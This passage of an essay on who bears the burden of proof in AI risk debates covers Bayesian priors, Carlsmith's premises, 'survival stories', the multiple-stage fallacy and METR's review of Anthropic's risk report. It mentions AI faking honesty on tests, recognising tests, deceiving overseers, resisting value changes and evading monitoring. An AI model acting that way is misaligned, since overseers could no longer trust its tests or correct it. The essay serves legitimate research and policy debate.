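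In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes's imaginary optimist makes the opposite demand. He objects to calling ruthlessness the "default" and describes it as "a very specific and strange thing to expect". Each side treats the other's prediction as one narrow possibility among many and concludes that the other has the burden of proof.

This reasoning works for the planet because a map is precise, and a match along every coastline would be very unlikely. "Fine" is much vaguer, since many different sets of motives might leave people unharmed. Another participant objected that nobody understands the range of possible goals well enough to say that nearly all of them lead to disaster. The participant also thought the argument was circular because it assumed from the start that an AI's goals would be unbounded. The commenter disagreed but admitted a good chance of being wrong, and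 said it would be progress to replace such arguments with a better understanding of AI. Geologists who knew how continents drift could similarly say which maps were likely.

Anyone who makes a prediction should give reasons for it, and both sides of the debate are making predictions. Armstrong challenged anyone who thinks a clever machine will be moral to argue for that view. Thorstad writes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that it takes a correspondingly strong argument to show that many agents would seek catastrophic amounts of power. Both demands are fair, although they are aimed at opposite sides.

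### How priors affect the conclusion

Priors differ widely even among people who worry about AI. Byrnes gives what he calls a caricature of a group larger than his own, who put the chance of human extinction at 5–50% and do not expect ruthless AI by default. He says his group considers even a 50% chance of survival far too optimistic.

Suppose one reader thinks there is a 90% chance that a certain AI has dangerous motives, or odds of 9 to 1, and another thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. An experiment then gives a result that is four times as likely if the AI's motives are benign as if they are dangerous. Each reader should divide their odds of danger by four. The first reader's odds fall to 9 to 4, or 69%, and the second's fall to 1 to 36, or about 3%.

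| Results of this strength | First reader's probability of danger | Second reader's probability of danger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10% |
| One | 69% | 3% |
| Two | 36% | 0.7% |
| Four | 3% | 0.04% |

After one result, both readers have reasoned correctly, but the first still thinks danger is more likely than not and the second thinks it unlikely. The first reader needs four such results to think danger about as unlikely as the second did after one. The results also have to be independent, because four versions of a test that the AI recognises as a test may provide little more evidence than one.

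More evidence will not make the readers agree if they interpret it differently. Suppose the AI passes a test of honesty that a benign system would pass 95% of the time. The second reader thinks a dangerous system would pass only 20% of the time, so this reader treats a pass as strong evidence that the AI is benign. The first reader expects a dangerous system to fake honesty and pass just as often as a benign one, so for this reader the probability stays at 90% no matter how many times the AI takes the test.

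The most useful evidence would be a result that both readers agreed in advance was much more likely under one view than the other. For example, researchers could secretly plant dangerous goals in some models and ask an auditing team to find them. If the team caught 90% of the planted goals and wrongly accused 10% of the normal models, a clean audit would be nine times as likely for a benign model as for a dangerous one. A clean audit would then lower the first reader's probability that a model is dangerous to 50%, and the second reader's to about 1%. The first reader could still object that planted goals are easier to find than goals that arise by themselves, so researchers would have to test the method on those too.

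Evidence can also move the second reader towards the first. A result would have to be 81 times as likely with dangerous motives as without them to take the second reader from 10% to 90%. One such result would be catching a model repeatedly hiding the same harmful aim in unrelated tasks, under conditions both readers had accepted as a fair test.

Companies already offer some evidence about hidden motives. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. It cites experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training processes, and the company's assessment of the models themselves. It also lists ways this conclusion could be wrong. For instance, models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and their tendencies may change suddenly as they grow.

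In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. She wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that outside scientists can form their own views. This would especially help our two readers, because an evaluator's verdict that the risk is "low" combines the evidence with the evaluator's own prior, and a reader with a different prior needs to see the evidence separately.

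### Six premises

The form of an argument can also affect who seems to have the burden. Thorstad sets out a leading argument for catastrophe, which he takes from Carlsmith. It makes six claims about the world by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
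4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. This problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

If each premise has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is 0.8<sup>6</sup>, or about 26%. If each has a 90% chance, the result is 53%, and if each has a 50% chance, it is less than 2%. These inputs are only illustrations.

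The calculation is correct only if each figure is the probability of a premise given that the earlier ones are true, which is how Carlsmith states them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that anyone builds powerful agents and an 80% chance that, if they do, some of the agents seek power. The chance of both is 40%. The overall chance that such agents seek power is also 40%, because they can do so only if someone builds them. Multiplying this 40% by the first 50% would give 20%, which is too low because it counts the doubt about whether anyone builds the agents twice.

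A list like this puts the burden of proof on people who expect catastrophe, because they have to defend all six premises, while a sceptic can concentrate on the weakest.

### Four ways to survive

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the argument round by asking how humanity could survive the next few thousand years. They describe four "survival stories":

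- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any systems that do want to destroy humanity.

Destruction here includes extinction, near-extinction and a permanent loss of the ability to make meaningful choices. It happens only if all four stories fail. The probability given to each story is the chance that it succeeds if the earlier ones have failed. The paper considers several imaginary readers.

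| Reader | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

These inputs are illustrative too. The strong optimist's and the pessimist's estimates differ by a factor of nine for each story, but by a factor of 6,561 for the chance of destruction.

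Cappelen and colleagues argue that the strong optimist is unreasonable, because every survival story faces a serious difficulty. A ban, for example, needs worldwide agreement, although each country would gain by continuing to develop AI. They think the chance of destruction is at least about 5%. To keep it at 5% or below, someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance must still give alignment and oversight together at least a 75% chance of working if neither plateau happens.

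*AI Survival Stories* openly puts the burden of proof on people who are sceptical of the risk. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, describes this as a change of starting point. In most debates, people assume that humanity will continue and ask what might destroy it, whereas here the assumption is that powerful AI will destroy humanity and the question is what might save it.

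The two forms are logically very similar. Giving alignment a 20% chance of success is the same as giving the premise "alignment fails" an 80% chance. But suppose a cautious reader gives a 20% chance to any claim that nobody has yet established. If the argument lists four steps that lead to destruction, the reader will put the chance of destruction at 0.2<sup>4</sup>, or 0.16%. If it lists four ways to survive, the reader will apply the same caution to those and put the chance of destruction at 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or 41%.

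The choice of baseline mostly affects the chance someone gives to alignment. Suppose the other three stories each have a 50% chance. Someone who holds the social baseline, and so gives alignment a 90% chance, will put the chance of destruction at about 1%. Someone who holds the optimiser baseline, and so gives alignment a 10% chance, will put the chance of destruction at about 11%. Two people who agreed about AI motives could disagree just as much about the chance of destruction if they had different views about whether a ban would work.

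### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky warned years ago that people can make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. He called this the multiple-stage fallacy. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, accuses the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who had reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, of committing it.

The blogger gave a 90% chance that people would ever build artificial superintelligence. He then gave a 30% chance that ordinary training would fail to align it, a 30% chance that better methods would also fail, a 40% chance that people would not shut it down after a near miss, and an 80% chance that it could defeat humanity. Multiplying these gives 2.6%.

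Harms accuses him of all three mistakes that Yudkowsky identified. People don't revise later probabilities enough after assuming that the earlier stages went badly. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. And they tend to give each stage a middling probability, so adding stages drives the total towards zero.

An invented example shows how much the first mistake can matter. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, ordinary training and better methods each have a 95% chance of working. If it is hard, each has a 45% chance. Ordinary training then works 70% of the time overall, which is the blogger's figure. But if ordinary training fails, alignment is probably hard, and the chance that better methods will work drops from 70% to 49%. That change raises his total from 2.6% to 4.4%.

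Bentham's Bulldog anticipated this charge in his review, writing that his estimates for the later stages already assumed that the earlier ones had gone badly, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. Even if each of five stages has a 90% chance of going wrong, the chance that all five do is only 59%. This is a reasonable defence of the method, and the objection about later probabilities shows only that his figure might be too low. The objection about other routes is stronger, because his list leaves out deliberate misuse, to which he separately gives 8%, and a gradual loss of human influence without any attempted takeover.

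Dividing survival into stages can mislead in the other direction. Harms gives the example of someone who estimates a 99% chance that humanity will survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years. The total chance of disaster is then 63%, although no single estimate sounds alarming.

Leonard Dung made the related criticism that the four survival stories may not cover every way to survive, in which case the calculation gives only an upper limit on the risk. For instance, aligned AIs might restrain misaligned ones. Adding a fifth story with a 20% chance would lower the pessimist's 66% to 52%. In a reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this in principle but doubt that they have missed much. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away. This comparison is too favorable to their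 method, because people have long experience of parties but no experience of living with superintelligence.

### Svarc's defence of alignment

In *Defending Alignment*, Rory Svarc argues that Cappelen and colleagues did not give good reasons to doubt the alignment story. They predicted that AI systems' goals would conflict with people's. Svarc answers that countries also have long-term goals that conflict with those of many people, but nobody infers from this alone that countries will destroy humanity. A further argument has to explain how conflict would lead to destruction.

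He makes a similar objection to their use of instrumental convergence. A father needs some power to look after his children, but that doesn't make it best for him to keep seeking more. To threaten humanity, an AI would have to find that power served its goals best overall, even at the cost of destroying people. He also says that many of the failures they cite came from systems unlike today's leading models, or from examples researchers had designed to go wrong.

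In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues are sympathetic to the points about conflict and power, but say they never tried to prove that alignment would fail. They claimed only that nobody should be as confident in alignment as the strong optimist is. Countries deter each other because their strength is roughly comparable, but people might be unable to deter a vastly more powerful AI. They also cite newer experiments in which leading models deceived their overseers or resisted changes to their values.

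Svarc wants a reason to think that powerful AI would destroy humanity, while his opponents want a reason to be very confident that it would not. The evidence could easily provide neither. Svarc also notices that his opponents seem to assume a "default path" to destruction that alignment methods must block, which is close to assuming the optimiser baseline. Someone who holds the social baseline accepts no such path until an argument establishes one, so the two sides disagree about how much alignment methods have to achieve.

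### When a low probability is enough

People can disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and still agree about what to do. Suppose *p* is the probability of catastrophe, *r* is the share of that risk that a precaution would remove, *L* is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and *C* is the cost of the precaution. Someone who wants to keep the expected loss as small as possible should take the precaution when

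*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 10,000 units. A safety review causes a loss of 1 unit and removes a tenth of the risk, so it is worth having if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.1%. After one experiment, the two readers whose odds began at 9 to 1 and 1 to 9 put the probability of dangerous motives at 69% and 3%. If they assume that such motives would lead to catastrophe, both should support the review. A long ban on development causes a loss of 500 units and removes half of the risk, so it is worth having only if the probability is above 10%. The first reader should therefore support the ban, and the second should oppose it.

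The choice of baseline therefore matters more for precautions that require greater sacrifices. Bentham's Bulldog thinks catastrophe is unlikely but still wants action. He estimates the risk at 2.6%, calls that "totally fucking insane" to accept, and thinks the world should do much more to prevent it. He objects to the book's pessimism partly because he fears readers will conclude that only a ban is worth trying. Harms denies that Yudkowsky and Soares think this, and points out that his own job at MIRI is alignment research.

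Unequal stakes alone do not decide who has the burden of proof. Other reasons to place it on developers are that they know the most about their systems and that they profit from releasing them while everyone else shares the danger. Many countries require drug companies to show that a medicine is safe before they sell it, without assuming that most new medicines are poisonous. Cappelen and colleagues describe similar proposals to license powerful AI systems before release. The alternative is to let companies release what they like and hold them liable for any damage. Liability gives them some reason to be careful, but it offers little protection against a disaster after which nobody could be held liable.

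### METR's review of Anthropic

A recent exchange between Anthropic and METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, shows how what people believe can differ from what they can prove. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as "low". Its previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document.

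METR published its assessment that October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

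METR and Anthropic agreed on the probability, but if developers have to show that their systems are safe, Anthropic had not fully done so, according to the review. METR's reason for agreeing also becomes weaker as models improve. A model that cannot cause a catastrophe is safe whatever its motives, so METR did not need to choose between the two baselines. The safety of a model that could cause one would depend on its motives and on people's ability to control it, and METR found those parts of Anthropic's case unconvincing.

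Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any part of the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers say they did not change their conclusions during the publication process.

METR had distinguished between belief and proof before. In May 2026, it published a review of Anthropic's claim that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. METR concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support that claim (METR, 2026).

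### Objections to precaution

Precaution is harder to apply when a danger builds up gradually. Vredenburgh points out that perhaps no single step in AI development raises the risk enough to justify stopping. Suppose a government forbids any project that adds more than 1% to the chance of catastrophe, and each year of AI development adds 0.2%. No single year's development breaks the rule, but after twenty years the total added risk is about 4%.

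Cappelen and colleagues answer that a sensible rule would count how much harder each year's development makes it to stop later development, as businesses and governments come to depend on AI. Eventually the total would cross the rule's limit. They accept that it may be hard to tell when this has happened. Anthropic has already met a version of this problem with a limit it set for itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

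Another objection is that one country or company may achieve little by stopping alone. If Europe banned AI development, the United States and China would probably continue. This is a strong objection to some unilateral bans, but a weaker one to safety tests, which a company can run whatever its rivals do. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety. She thinks a lasting reduction in risk will probably require shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and internationally.

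Caution can also lead to deaths, since delaying advanced AI might delay treatments for disease. Cappelen and colleagues note that AI could also make other threats to humanity less likely. If a pandemic that AI could have prevented would also be catastrophic, then building AI and waiting both carry a small chance of disaster, and the size of the stakes is no longer a reason to wait. People then have to compare the probabilities of the two disasters, so their baselines matter again.

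Cappelen and colleagues suggest that preventing a small accident could make a larger one more likely. They imagine that in 2030 a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same safety system and destroys humanity. They want people to be ready to press for a ban if an accident occurs, but they do not recommend causing accidents or letting them happen. The story is a reason not to treat a run of prevented accidents as proof of safety. It does not justify removing a safeguard, because the safeguard's benefit is much more certain than the political effect of a disaster.

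The argument from stakes can also justify too much. If any chance of an enormous loss justified any precaution, anyone could justify stopping all scientific research by inventing a terrible enough story about it. The argument therefore needs some evidence for the probability of the loss. For AI, that evidence includes incidents in which models have already deceived people and evaded monitoring, though these incidents were far from catastrophic.

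Developers may fairly complain if nothing they do could ever count as proof. A regulator who treats a model's bad behavior as evidence of danger and its good behavior as evidence of deception has in effect banned the technology, and should defend that policy as a ban. It would be more workable for the regulator to specify in advance what a company has to demonstrate. For example, the regulator might let a company cite a clean audit as evidence of safety only after independent auditors have found nine out of ten goals secretly planted in its models. Both camps could dispute the threshold, but they could at least agree on whether a company had met it.
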